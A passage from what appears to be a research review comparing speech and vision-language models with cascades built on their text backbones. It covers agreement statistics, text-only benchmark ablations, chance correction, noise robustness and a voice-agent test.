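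Synthetic speech makes the surplus over the original sentence zero almost by construction. People label a written sentence, and software with no access to the label reads the sentence aloud, so the voice cannot reveal more about the label than the sentence does. The audio can still have a surplus over a recogniser's transcript, because the recogniser may lose a word that is audible in the recording. In an example from Jung and Choi (2026), *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, recognition turns a question about the calendar of the Qing dynasty into one about the calendar of "the first dynasty".

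This argument does not fully establish the hypothesis. Zero surplus means that the best possible listener can do no better than the best possible reader of the transcript, but two actual systems can still give different answers because their language models can draw different conclusions from the same words. For example, in Billa's results on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test, Ultravox has a kappa of 0.65 with a cascade that uses a different language model and 0.78 with one that uses Ultravox's own backbone. The task is text-sufficient in both comparisons, so the surplus cannot explain the difference.

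Inferring equivalence from zero surplus also requires assuming that the speech model recovers the words about as well as a recogniser does, and that it then processes them as its backbone would process text. Only experiments can establish either assumption. A large surplus doesn't imply that the speech model and its cascade will behave differently, since the model can ignore the tone of voice and still agree with the cascade.

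### Ultravox and its matched cascade

Billa's study covers four speech models (Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio, Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Google's Gemini), five cascades and six tasks. In four of the tasks, synthetic voices read written text aloud: sorting news items by topic (AG News), judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), answering commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA), and answering trivia questions. The other two use clips of actors from television shows, and the model has to name the speaker's emotion (MELD) or detect sarcasm (MUStARD).

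Billa uses the term "matched-backbone testing" for comparing a speech model with a cascade that feeds a transcript to the same backbone. The method works well for Ultravox because anyone can download its backbone, Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody outside Google can build a matched cascade for Gemini, so its agreement with any other cascade, whether high or low, is weak evidence about how much of its behaviour comes from its text backbone.

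The Ultravox results are the strongest support for the hypothesis. The kappas, accuracies and same-wrong-answer rates in the table come from Billa. The other two columns are estimates that assume each label is used equally often and the cascade is as accurate as Ultravox.

| Task | Options | Ultravox's accuracy | Kappa | Answers that differ (estimate) | CAPA (estimate) | Same-wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
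| AG News | 4 | 87% | 0.93 | 5% | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 67% | 0.78 | 18% | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 84% | 0.75 | 13% | 0.53 | Always 1 |

Swapping one version of Whisper for another in the cascade gives a ceiling of 0.93 to 0.98. Ultravox reaches the lower end of that range on AG News, so replacing the cascade with Ultravox changes about as many answers there as replacing one recogniser with another. It falls well short on the other two tasks. On CommonsenseQA, if the mismatched cascade's 0.65 is the lower reference, Ultravox's 0.78 is 39% to 46% of the way from there to the ceiling. This is clear evidence of a shared backbone, but Ultravox and the cascade are far from equivalent on this task.

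Agreement is also easiest on news topics, because a few words such as "football" or "stocks" are enough to classify a story. A model can mishear much of it and still agree with the cascade. Two systems that misclassify a story will also probably choose the same wrong topic. For example, a story about a technology company's earnings could go under business or under science and technology. The 0.96 would be easier to interpret alongside the rate for an unrelated language model reading the same transcripts. The 0.85 on CommonsenseQA is stronger evidence, because the tempting wrong option changes from question to question and uniform guessing would give 0.25.

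Ultravox's high agreement with a matched cascade is unsurprising, because Fixie.ai trained it to imitate its text backbone. Kappa between the two comes close to measuring how well that training worked. The training target depends only on the words, so a model that matched it perfectly would give the same response to a sentence however the speaker said it. Ultravox therefore shows that a speech model can behave like a cascade, but it is weak evidence about speech models trained in other ways.

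### Emotion and sarcasm

If agreement on text-sufficient tasks comes from the transcript, it should fall when the answer depends on the voice, and it does. In one set of results, Ultravox's kappa with its Whisper cascade is 0.93 on AG News, 0.80 on CommonsenseQA and 0.74 on SST-2, but 0.56 on emotion, where the same-wrong-answer rate is 0.68. Agreement also drops on sarcasm.

The type of task is confounded with the type of speech. Every text-sufficient task uses a synthetic voice reading a complete sentence, while the other two tasks use actors in scenes, who may mumble or interrupt each other. A recogniser and a speech model are likely to make more errors on the acted clips, and different ones, which would lower agreement even on a question about the plain meaning of the words. MELD's labels also lower kappa by themselves, because "neutral" is the most common of its seven emotions. To separate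 these causes, a tester could ask text-sufficient questions about the television clips and compare the kappa with the one for emotion.

If a speech model disagrees with its cascade because it uses the speaker's tone, it should be good at detecting emotion and sarcasm. In the baseline runs for one of Billa's experiments, Ultravox identifies the emotion in 41% of clips and Qwen2-Audio in about 44%. On sarcasm, which has only two possible answers, they score 57% and 53%. At that level many answers are close to guesses, and two systems that guess will disagree even if neither is sensitive to tone. Billa interprets the results similarly. Using probes, he finds traces of pitch and loudness in the models' internal states, but these seem to have little influence on the answers.

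The 44% may also be a low estimate of what Qwen2-Audio can do, since Chu and colleagues report 55.3% for it on MELD. Different prompts or answer extraction methods could explain the gap, and either could also change the agreement score.

### The backbone of Qwen2-Audio

Qwen2-Audio is Billa's main counterexample. Its kappa with its cascade is between 0.54 and 0.85, compared with 0.75 to 0.93 for Ultravox, and his first abstract said that it "genuinely diverges". He attributed the divergence to its architecture. For the cascade he used Qwen2-7B, the backbone that the name Qwen2-Audio suggests.

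But Qwen2-7B is the wrong model. Chu and colleagues, who built Qwen2-Audio, name the older Qwen-7B as its "foundational component" and cite the 2023 report on that model. The dimensions of Qwen2-7B also don't match. It has 28 layers with 28 query heads each, according to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), while Das gives 32 layers of 32 heads for Qwen2-Audio. Billa's own measurements of Qwen2-Audio also cover 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31.

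Other researchers have used three different stand-ins for Qwen2-Audio's text backbone. Foo and colleagues list Qwen-7B-Chat as the backbone. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SpeechIQ*, compare Qwen2-Audio with a cascade built on Qwen-7B. Das uses Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a later related model with the same arrangement of attention heads. No exact match exists, and these choices are compatible because they suit slightly different needs. Qwen-7B is the starting point, while the chat version follows instructions better. Any of the three is a better reference than Qwen2-7B.

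So some of the disagreement in Billa's comparison for Qwen2-Audio may come from differences between two generations of Alibaba's language models, which is the problem that matched-backbone testing was meant to remove. The size of the effect is unknown, but matching Ultravox's backbone raised its kappa by 0.13 on CommonsenseQA, which gives a rough idea. If Qwen2-Audio's lowest kappa rose by the same amount, it would be 0.67, still below Ultravox's lowest. The difference between the two models may well remain after a correct match, though it would be smaller.

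The architectural explanation is weaker. Billa attributes the divergence to a cross-attention encoder, but Chu and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio as only an encoder, a pooling layer and the language model. A simpler possible explanation is that Ultravox's language model is frozen and Qwen2-Audio's is not, so Qwen2-Audio has had far more opportunity to diverge from the text model it started from. One model of each kind is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

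### Speech input compared with the original text

*Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs* (Cuervo, Seto and colleagues, 2025) compares speech models with a backbone that reads the exact words. It defines the text–speech understanding gap as the original language model's accuracy on written questions minus the speech model's accuracy on spoken versions of the same questions. The paper averages this gap over six tests of knowledge, reasoning and language understanding, most of them multiple choice.

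They also run the text twin of each speech model, which splits the gap into what the model lost on text during its speech training and what it loses when the same words arrive as sound. In percentage points, the averages are:

| Speech model | Backbone on text | Total gap | Lost on text | Lost from text to speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 71.5 | 17.8 | 2.2 | 15.6 |
| DiVA | 78.7 | 26.1 | 3.0 | 23.1 |
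| GLM-4-Voice | 83.5 | 20.1 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 81.7 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B loses only 2.2 points, so the recordings are clear enough for a good recogniser, but Qwen2-Audio loses 17.8. On OpenBookQA, a science test, Qwen2-Audio scores 39.6% on speech, while its backbone scores 76.7% on text. The two must therefore give different answers to at least 37% of those questions, which is too many for any correction for chance to make them equivalent. This supports Billa's conclusion that Qwen2-Audio diverges, without relying on his choice of backbone.

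When a speech model disagrees with a text model on a task that can be solved from the transcript alone, it is usually a sign that the speech model understands the input less well, not that it is getting something extra from the sound. Qwen2-Audio disagrees here because it fails on spoken questions that it can mostly answer when given them as text.

A cascade with a different backbone can distort the comparison. In the same figures, Qwen2-Audio is 25.7 points behind the cascade with Qwen2.5-7B, but about 10 of those points are due to Qwen2.5-7B being a better language model than the one Qwen2-Audio started from.

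DiVA is a speech model built on Llama. Its developers reported freezing Llama-3-8B, but Cuervo and colleagues found that the released version appears to come from Llama-3.1-8B and that its weights differ from that model's too. A tester who trusted the description would have compared DiVA with the wrong text model, and would also have expected that model, given a transcript, to behave exactly like DiVA.

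To find out what causes the gap, Cuervo and colleagues trained a series of speech models from Qwen2.5-3B and measured two divergences between next-token distributions. In the notation used for the reference runs, with the question left out, they are

$$\text{forgetting} = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(B(t)\,\|\,M(t)\big), \qquad \text{misalignment} = \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(t)\,\|\,M(a)\big)$$

where $a$ can mix spoken and written stretches of the same passage. Forgetting compares the backbone with the text twin, and misalignment compares the text twin with the model when it receives speech. Among the models trained on audiobooks and conversational recordings, misalignment alone predicts about 75% of the variation in accuracy on speech. Forgetting adds almost nothing to that prediction, although it does predict accuracy on text.

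The training objective had a large effect on misalignment. Most developers train the model to predict the next word of the transcript, but doing this with audiobooks and conversations increased misalignment as training went on. Misalignment shrank with distillation, in which the model receives speech and learns to reproduce the probabilities that the backbone assigns when it reads the words. The final recipe adds a small amount of synthetic speech on topics where the model is furthest from its backbone, and reduces the gap to 4.6 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 6.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter one.

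Developers can therefore train a speech model to agree with its backbone. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* introduces a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model when its internal states and answers on speech resemble those on text. If such methods spread, more speech models will behave like Ultravox on text-sufficient tasks. Success isn't guaranteed, since DiVA's developers also used distillation and DiVA has the largest gap in the table.

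### Text-sufficient questions about natural speech

Wan and colleagues come closest to filling the gap in Billa's design. They took 800 long recordings of natural speech from financial meetings, the European Parliament and medical settings, and had GPT-4o write three five-option questions about each one from its transcript, so the questions can be answered from text alone. Most of the study compares systems with different language models, but one experiment compares each speech model with a cascade built on the same base model. That experiment was published the year before Billa's paper, whose first abstract claimed to control for the backbone "for the first time". The revised abstract omits this claim.

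Each matched cascade is more accurate than the speech model built on the same backbone. Whisper with Qwen-7B answers 91.7% of the questions correctly, and Qwen2-Audio answers 83.9%. Whisper with Llama-3-8B scores 95.7%, and DeSTA2, which is based on Llama-3-8B, scores 83.9%. The largest difference is between Whisper with Vicuna-13B, at 87.3%, and SALMONN, at 60.3%. Wan and colleagues report accuracy rather than item-by-item agreement, and they did not test Ultravox. Still, differences of 8 to 27 points rule out equivalence between these three speech models and their cascades on these recordings.

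They suspect that multimodal training damages the language model's reasoning, but another of their results suggests that Qwen2-Audio's lower score may come from transcription errors instead. They asked it to transcribe the recordings and gave the transcripts to Qwen2-7B, the language model in their standard cascades. This combination scored 84.2%, almost the same as Qwen2-Audio's own 83.9%, while Qwen2-7B scored 93.1% with Whisper's transcripts. Qwen2-Audio gets 20% of the words wrong and Whisper about 12%, which alone could explain the gap. Cuervo and colleagues found that Qwen2-Audio loses only 2.2 points on written questions, which fits this explanation.

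SALMONN seems to fail for a different reason. It gets under 15% of the words wrong, not much worse than Whisper, but still answers far fewer questions correctly than its matched cascade. It evidently has the words but doesn't use them well. Its developers had trouble getting it to follow unfamiliar instructions, and long multiple-choice questions may still cause that problem. A low agreement score wouldn't distinguish between the two models' failures, so a tester looking for the cause also has to check the transcripts.

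Wan and colleagues also found a behaviour that appears to be inherited from the backbone. They collected 17 questions that the recordings do not answer, because of errors in the reference transcripts, and counted how often each system chose an answer instead of "none of the above". The cascade with Llama-3-8B did so 7 times, and DeSTA2, the speech model with the same backbone, did so 12 times. The cascades with Qwen-7B and Vicuna-13B did so twice and once, and the speech models with those backbones did so 4 times each. The speech model that guessed most therefore had the backbone that guessed most. Seventeen questions and three pairs are very little evidence, but the comparison could be repeated on a larger scale, and it does not require either system to answer correctly.

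### Noise

In Billa's tests, noise reduced the accuracy of speech models more than that of Whisper cascades. At 0 decibels, where the noise is as loud as the speech, the cascades lost between 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points and the speech models between 3.9 and 12.7. Gemini was more accurate than the cascade in quiet conditions on SST-2 and CommonsenseQA but declined the most on both. These results are surprising because when a recogniser turns "heat down" into "feet down", the cascade's language model never gets the original sound, whereas a speech model might still work out what the speaker meant. Billa attributes this to Whisper's training on noisy audio and expects the same result with most modern recognisers.

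It did not extend to Korean. Jung and Choi had a synthetic voice read 1,500 questions, mixed in noise at seven levels, and gave each system the passage containing the answer as written text. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is approximately its backbone. The share of answers that exactly match the reference was:

| Condition | Matched cascade | Qwen2.5-Omni | Difference |
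|---|---|---|---|
| Original text of the question | 0.729 | Not tested | |
| Clean speech | 0.723 | 0.761 | 0.038 |
| 0 dB | 0.678 | 0.725 | 0.047 |
| −10 dB | 0.456 | 0.555 | 0.099 |

Direct audio input may avoid information loss in the transcript, as Jung and Choi suggest, but most of Qwen2.5-Omni's lead in clean conditions must have another cause. The cascade's language model scores 0.729 when given the original text instead of a transcript, so perfect recognition would add only 0.006. The remaining 0.032 of the lead probably comes from changes that Qwen2.5-Omni's training made to the language model, or from differences in how the two systems respond to the prompt. Running Qwen2.5-Omni on the written questions would show which.

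Each system's drop from its own clean score shows the effect of noise more clearly. At 0 dB the cascade loses 0.045 and Qwen2.5-Omni loses 0.036, a difference of about 14 questions out of 1,500. At −10 dB the losses are 0.267 and 0.206, a clear advantage for the speech model. At the noise level Billa used, the Korean results show little benefit from direct audio, but also none of the extra fragility he found.

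Language is one possible reason. Many Korean word elements are a single syllable, so one wrong character can change the question. When the transcript had exactly one wrong character, the cascade's exact-match score was only 0.534. Warning the language model that the transcript might contain errors didn't help. The choice of speech model may matter just as much. Qwen2.5-Omni has by far the smallest gap of the four in Cuervo and colleagues' comparison, and Billa did not test it.

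Speech models that take audio directly have their own typical errors. *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), the source of the "heat down" example, compares a smaller Qwen2.5-Omni with a cascade on spoken commands at 5 dB. The speech model often recovers the intended command when the transcript is badly wrong, but in one case it identifies the right kind of request and replaces "rap" with "rock". These are selected examples, so they don't show how often each error occurs, but they suggest that the two systems fail on different items in noise.

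The quality of the recogniser can even determine whether direct speech or a transcript gives higher accuracy. *From Sound to Sense* (2026) describes a model that finds objects in satellite images from a spoken description, and compares direct speech with transcripts fed to the same model's text input on 500 descriptions. Direct speech gave 72.0% accuracy. Transcripts from a weak recogniser gave 53.0%, while those from a much better one gave 80.8%, almost the same as the 81.0% for the true text.

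## Runs with the sound or image removed

When a speech model and its backbone agree, they may both have worked out the answer from the question alone. Text-only runs, which leave out the recording or picture and any transcript or caption, show how often a model can do this. For example, one question in the audio benchmark MMAU asks for the source of a "moo sound", which can be answered without hearing the recording.

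A low text-only score doesn't show that a model does more than its backbone could. On Billa's spoken news task, Ultravox without the recording would have to guess among the four topic names and would score about 25%. With the recording, it gives nearly the same answers as its backbone does from a transcript.

Text-only runs also miss knowledge that a model uses only when it has an image. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) gave five models altered pictures, such as a chicken with three legs, and asked how many legs "this animal" has. The question can't be answered without the picture. The models gave the answer for the ordinary version 75.70% of the time. This error may come from training on images as well as on text, but a backbone that read the caption "a chicken" would probably make it too.

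### Audio benchmarks without the audio

In April 2026 Foo and colleagues published text-only results for eight audio models on three benchmarks, counting two modes of Qwen3-Omni as separate models. They ran each model with and without the audio, and gave the same questions to its text backbone. These are the percentages of correct answers on 1,000 MMAU questions about speech, music and other sounds:

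| Model | Backbone alone | Model without audio | Model with audio | Text-prior rate | Rate above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 45.5 | 60.9 | 75.0 | 81% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Omni (Instruct) | 50.8 | 56.6 | 77.4 | 73% | 60% |
| Qwen3-Omni (Thinking) | 38.6 | 55.8 | 76.2 | 73% | 60% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 23.0 | 39.6 | 55.9 | 71% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 45.5 | 48.7 | 74.8 | 65% | 48% |
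| Qwen2-Audio | 38.5 | 38.3 | 63.9 | 60% | 34% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 28.9 | 29.0 | 60.4 | 48% | 11% |
| DeSTA-2.5 | 28.4 | 28.1 | 65.2 | 43% | 8% |
| Average | 37.4 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 65% | 45% |

The text-prior rate is a model's score without audio divided by its score with audio. The paper's main finding, that models keep 60–72% of their score without audio, comes from averaging this rate on each of the three benchmarks.

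The share of its score that a model keeps without the sound or image can be misleading, because it includes correct guesses. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), LLaVA, an open image model, answers 94% of 300 yes-or-no questions correctly with the images and 50% without them. It keeps 53% of its score, but only because it answers "no" every time without the images, which is right for half the questions.

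The last column of the table subtracts chance from both scores before dividing:

$$\frac{A_{none} - c}{A_{full} - c}$$

where $A_{none}$ and $A_{full}$ are the scores without and with the audio and $c$ is the score expected from blind guessing, 25% on MMAU. The average becomes 19.6/43.6, or 45%. The same correction lowers the rate from 60% to 29% on MMAR, a benchmark that mixes speech, music and sounds, and from 72% to 42% on the larger MMAU-Pro. The models therefore keep about 30% to 45% of what they score above chance, which is still a lot for a test of listening.

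The correction matters most for the models with the lowest scores. DeSTA-2.5 falls from 43% to 8%. Its score without audio is 3.1 points above chance, and the sampling error on 1,000 questions is about 2.8 points either way, so the model may be close to guessing when it has no audio. Audio Flamingo 3 keeps 72% after the correction, so the original conclusion holds up well for that model.

Subtracting 25% assumes that a model always picks an option. If a model instead replies that it received no recording, it gets no credit and can score below chance. This may have happened with Voxtral's backbone, Ministral-3B, which scores 20.0% on the multiple-choice part of MMAU-Pro, where guessing would give 25.9%.

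The drop also varies widely between kinds of question, which the averages don't show. Removing the audio lowers scores by 27.7 points on MMAU's speech questions and 18.8 on its music questions, but by only 2.9 points on the 1,047 questions about sounds in MMAU-Pro. Speech questions depend most on the recording, but many may need only the words. Foo and colleagues did not give the backbones transcripts, so their results don't show how much of the 27.7 points a transcript would recover.

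On MMAU-Pro's open-ended questions, the models do slightly better without the audio, scoring 67.9 without it and 66.0 with it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged those answers and is also the backbone of two of the models, so a difference this small is weak evidence that the audio interferes with their answers.

### Image benchmarks without the image

Image benchmarks have the same problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time on six image and video benchmarks. Without the visual input, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They often described pictures they had not been given, hence the paper's title.

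This figure also includes guessing, and one of the six benchmarks consists entirely of yes-or-no questions. Asadi and colleagues give enough counts to correct it for three models on three benchmarks. MMMU-Pro covers academic subjects and, as they describe it, has four options per question. MedXpertQA-MM covers medicine and MicroVQA microscopy, both with five options. In each cell, the first number is the share of accuracy kept without the image and the second is the share kept above chance:

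| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 63%, 45% | 73%, 57% | 55%, 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 67%, 52% | 75%, 64% | 49%, 31% |
| MicroVQA | 71%, 57% | 71%, 57% | 47%, 25% |

The corrected values average 47%, close to the 45% for audio models on MMAU. Asadi and colleagues write that for every model and benchmark, the score without images is larger than the amount the images add. For that to be true, every first number would have to be above 50%, but two of Gemini-3-Pro's are not. The counts come from a second experiment in the paper, so they may reflect a separate run.

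In that experiment, Asadi and colleagues "cleaned" the benchmarks by removing every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed 74–77% of the questions, but three models guessing randomly and independently would also remove 58% of four-option questions and 49% of five-option questions. The share of questions that at least one model answers correctly also grows with the number of models. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models is right without the image on 46% of 4,751 questions. With only four of the five models, the share is between 38% and 46%, depending on which one is left out.

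Scores on the cleaned questions are hard to interpret for a related reason. The cleaning kept only questions that the model had answered wrongly from the text alone, so a model that ignored its images and always repeated its text-only answer would score zero. On the 240 questions that remain in MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scores 15.4% with the images. This is below the 20% expected from guessing, but it is the share of questions on which GPT-5.1's answer changed from wrong to right once it had the image.

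Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) separate guessing from image use more carefully in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They asked eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. A medical language model, MedGemma-27B-text, received only the questions and scored 55.3%, higher than two multimodal models that had the X-rays, LLaVA-Med (47.9%) and Mistral-Small-4 (46.6%). MedGemma-27B-text is not the backbone of either, so the comparison provides little evidence about what they inherit from their backbones.

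Much of the 55.3% comes from the text model's tendency to answer "yes". It scores 91.8% on a group of 452 questions where the patient always has the condition named in the question. Lotfinia and colleagues therefore also use balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" with its accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On the 1,976 questions that depend on the X-ray, the text model has a balanced accuracy of 53.0%. The best multimodal model, Gemma-4-26B, has 63.4%, so it does use the images, although its lead is modest.

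On some image benchmarks, the answers are hard to guess without the image. On the original questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models score 40–69% with the image and 5–9% without it. Refusals may account for part of that drop, but the text of these questions clearly contains far fewer clues to the answer than the text of MMAU's.

### Equal scores and equal answers

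LLaVA-Med and Mistral-Small-4 score within 1.3 points of each other on the X-ray questions, but they give opposite answers to more than nine in ten of the 1,852 questions about whether a condition is present. LLaVA-Med answers "yes" to everything, while Mistral-Small-4 answers "yes" to only 8.4% of those questions.

Qwen2-Audio scores 38.3% on MMAU without audio, and its text backbone scores 38.5%. Foo and colleagues report only accuracies for this comparison, so the two models could still differ on many questions.

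They do compare each model's results with and without audio on individual questions. The table gives their category names and the average shares for MMAU. They report the first two shares, and the other two follow from the accuracies. The last column shows what would happen if a model with the same 68.6% score guessed blindly whenever the audio was missing:

| Category | With audio | Without audio | Share of questions | Share under blind guessing |
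|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-solvable | Right | Right | 39.5% | 17% |
| Audio-needed | Right | Wrong | 29.1% | 51% |
| Audio-harmful | Wrong | Right | 5.1% | 8% |
| Unsolvable | Wrong | Wrong | 26.3% | 24% |

Accuracy differs by 24 points between the two runs, but 34% of the answers change between right and wrong. The two runs' answers match on between 39.5% and 65.8% of questions, depending on how often both answers are the same wrong option.

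Luck also affects the labels. With blind guessing, 17% of the questions would be labelled "text-solvable", so a question can get that label even if the text doesn't contain the answer. About 8% would be labelled "audio-harmful", more than the 5.1% observed, so this category isn't evidence that audio harms the models.

Foo and colleagues then cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and tested the pieces separately. They found that only 4.2% of MMAU's audio-needed questions got no correct answer from any piece, and they conclude that the benchmark rarely requires the whole recording. But one correct answer counts as success, and a model that guessed independently on five pieces would be right at least once 76% of the time. The share of questions that need the whole recording is therefore probably higher than 4.2%.

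Comparing a model's answers with and without the image does not always show whether an answer came from the image. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison and labels a case ambiguous when the model gives a confident answer without the image and a different one with it. The image may have supplied the information, or its presence may only have prompted a different guess.

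An unchanged answer can also be ambiguous. In *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) discuss a question about the capital of Wyoming, shown with a map that highlights the state. A model could identify Wyoming from either the text or the map. If it answers "Cheyenne" both with and without the map, the text was enough, but the model may still have used the map when it had one.

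Zhang and colleagues had people judge whether each of 3,000 benchmark questions requires the text, the image, either one alone, or both together. Labels based on which inputs let models answer correctly matched the human ones 41.5% of the time on average, compared with 25% for random labels. Their statistical method reached 61.3%. People's labels depend partly on what they know, so perfect agreement isn't a realistic goal, but models' right and wrong answers are a poor guide to which inputs a given question requires.

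### Removing an input and replacing it

Some testers replace the audio with silence instead of leaving it out. For Qwen2-Audio, 30 seconds of silence would add about 750 vectors to the prompt, so both the silence itself and the missing information could lower the score.

Lotfinia and colleagues show that a model's text-only score can depend heavily on whether the image is removed or replaced. When they removed the X-ray, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions about whether a condition was present and kept 64.3% of its correct answers. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat, it never answered "yes" and kept at most 41.3% of its correct answers. Gemma-4 refused to answer any of these questions without an image but answered more than half of them with the noise image.

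The wording of the prompt also affects the score. Asadi and colleagues normally asked the question as if the image were there. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and rose in 5. They suggest that a model uses hidden patterns in the questions when it behaves as if it had an image, and reasons more conservatively when told to guess. A simpler explanation may be that the model puts less effort into its answer when told to guess. In either case, a test that asks for guesses can underestimate how much of a benchmark a model can answer from the text.

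### The model without its input and the backbone

A multimodal model run without its audio or image can behave differently from its text backbone, so a tester can't assume that one can replace the other. In the MMAU results, models run without audio score an average of 7.2 points higher than their backbones. Foo and colleagues take this as a sign that multimodal training makes models better at answering from text alone.

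Audio Flamingo 3, Voxtral and the Thinking mode of Qwen3-Omni, three of the eight models, account for 85% of that difference. The difference is 0.3 points or less for DeSTA-2.5, Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-Audio. Part of the overall difference may reflect how readily a model guesses, since the Thinking version of Qwen3-Omni's backbone scores 12.2 points below the Instruct version on the same questions, though the two presumably have similar knowledge.

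Training on similar questions is another likely cause. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni have the same backbone, which scores 45.5% on MMAU. Without audio, Audio Flamingo 3 scores 60.9% and Qwen2.5-Omni scores 48.7%. Audio Flamingo 3 also beats its backbone by 12.9 points on MMAU-Pro but scores 2.2 points below it on MMAR. General skill at guessing should have helped on all three benchmarks.

Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a small text-only Qwen2.5 model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model they compared it with and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. A high text-only score can therefore come from later training on a benchmark's questions, not only from what the original backbone had already learned.

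Multimodal training can also make a model worse on text. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with its backbone, Vicuna-1.5-7B, on two text-only benchmarks, MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects) and ARC (science questions). They gave both models the same text, and repeated the comparison with a pair of Qwen models.

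| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7B (text) | 53.87% | 0.2011 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (multimodal) | 39.77% | 0.4202 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (text) | 83.38% | 0.0341 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct (multimodal) | 81.00% | 0.0779 |

Expected calibration error measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. The tester groups answers by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If LLaVA is overconfident in every group, its error of 0.42 means it is about 82% confident on average but right 40% of the time. On the same assumption, Vicuna is 74% confident on average and right 54% of the time. Two other ways of estimating confidence give smaller errors for both models, but LLaVA's error is still larger than Vicuna's.

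The difference in accuracy also means that LLaVA and Vicuna give different answers to at least 14.1% of the questions, and probably more, so LLaVA without an image is a poor substitute for its backbone.

The Qwen pair differs by only 2.4 points, so not every multimodal model shows a drop as large as LLaVA's. Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, while the multimodal version has also had instruction tuning, so some of the difference in calibration may come from that tuning.

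LLaVA doesn't seem to have lost the knowledge it needs. Kim, Choi and colleagues froze its weights and trained a small module to supply vectors in place of the missing image. Accuracy rose from 39.77% to 62.23%, above Vicuna's. The module was trained on 2,000 questions from the same tests' training sets, so it may partly have learned how to get LLaVA to answer multiple-choice questions.

Giving LLaVA a caption instead of the picture does not make it equivalent to its backbone either. On 4,500 questions about pictures, Kim, Choi and colleagues found that LLaVA scored 88.29% with the picture and 72.30% with a detailed caption it had written itself. It scored 84.36% with new pictures that an image generator drew from those captions. The generator never received the original pictures, so it could add only plausible guesses to the information in the captions. Most of the 16-point drop therefore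 seems to come from how LLaVA handles written descriptions, a weakness that a backbone trained only on text might not share.

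## Tests that change the sound or the format while the content stays fixed

Removing a recording takes away the speaker's words along with the tone of voice and any background sounds. To find out whether a model uses anything beyond the words, a tester can keep the words and change only how they sound. If the right answer changes with the sound, a model that relies on the words alone can't get every version right.

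A tester can also keep the content and change its format, for example by giving a model the same question as typed text and as a picture of that text. The right answer stays the same, so if the model's answer changes, the format probably caused the change.

### The same words with a different sound

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) introduces VoxParity, a test for voice agents, which are systems that take calls and carry out actions such as making a payment. It has 183 scenarios from 14 sectors, including banking, healthcare and emergency services. In one scenario, a customer tells a utility company to schedule a disconnection for Friday. The agent should do so in the plain version, but in the other version a medical monitor beeps in the background, and the rules for utilities require a hold on the disconnection.

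Other scenarios add a second voice coaching the caller, a child's voice placing a bet, or noise over the name of a drug. About half depend on the caller's state, such as sobbing or a frightened whisper. The agent chooses an action from a menu, and a program scores it 1 if it matches the expected action, gives partial credit for some acceptable alternatives, and scores it 0 otherwise. Each scenario has the same words in every version, whereas Billa's lower kappas for emotion and sarcasm came from different recordings than those used for his text-sufficient tasks.

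The main results use 206 calls that contain a cue, meaning a sound that departs from the scenario's default version. A system could score well on these calls without using the sound, just by having a good language model or a cautious manner, so Mangla also runs each system's text twin on the exact transcript. The score with audio minus the text twin's score estimates how much hearing the call helped.

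Some of that difference could come from transcription. When noise covers the name of a drug, for instance, a recogniser may leave a gap, and a language model that sees the gap may correctly ask the caller to repeat the name. Mangla measures this effect with a cascade of Whisper and the language model gpt-oss-120b, and subtracts it:

$$\text{gain} = \big[S_M(a) - S_M(t)\big] - \big[S_C(a) - S_C(t)\big]$$

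$S_M$ is the system's average score and $S_C$ is the cascade's, while $a$ stands for the recordings and $t$ for the exact transcripts. Mangla calls this difference of differences the words-only null test.

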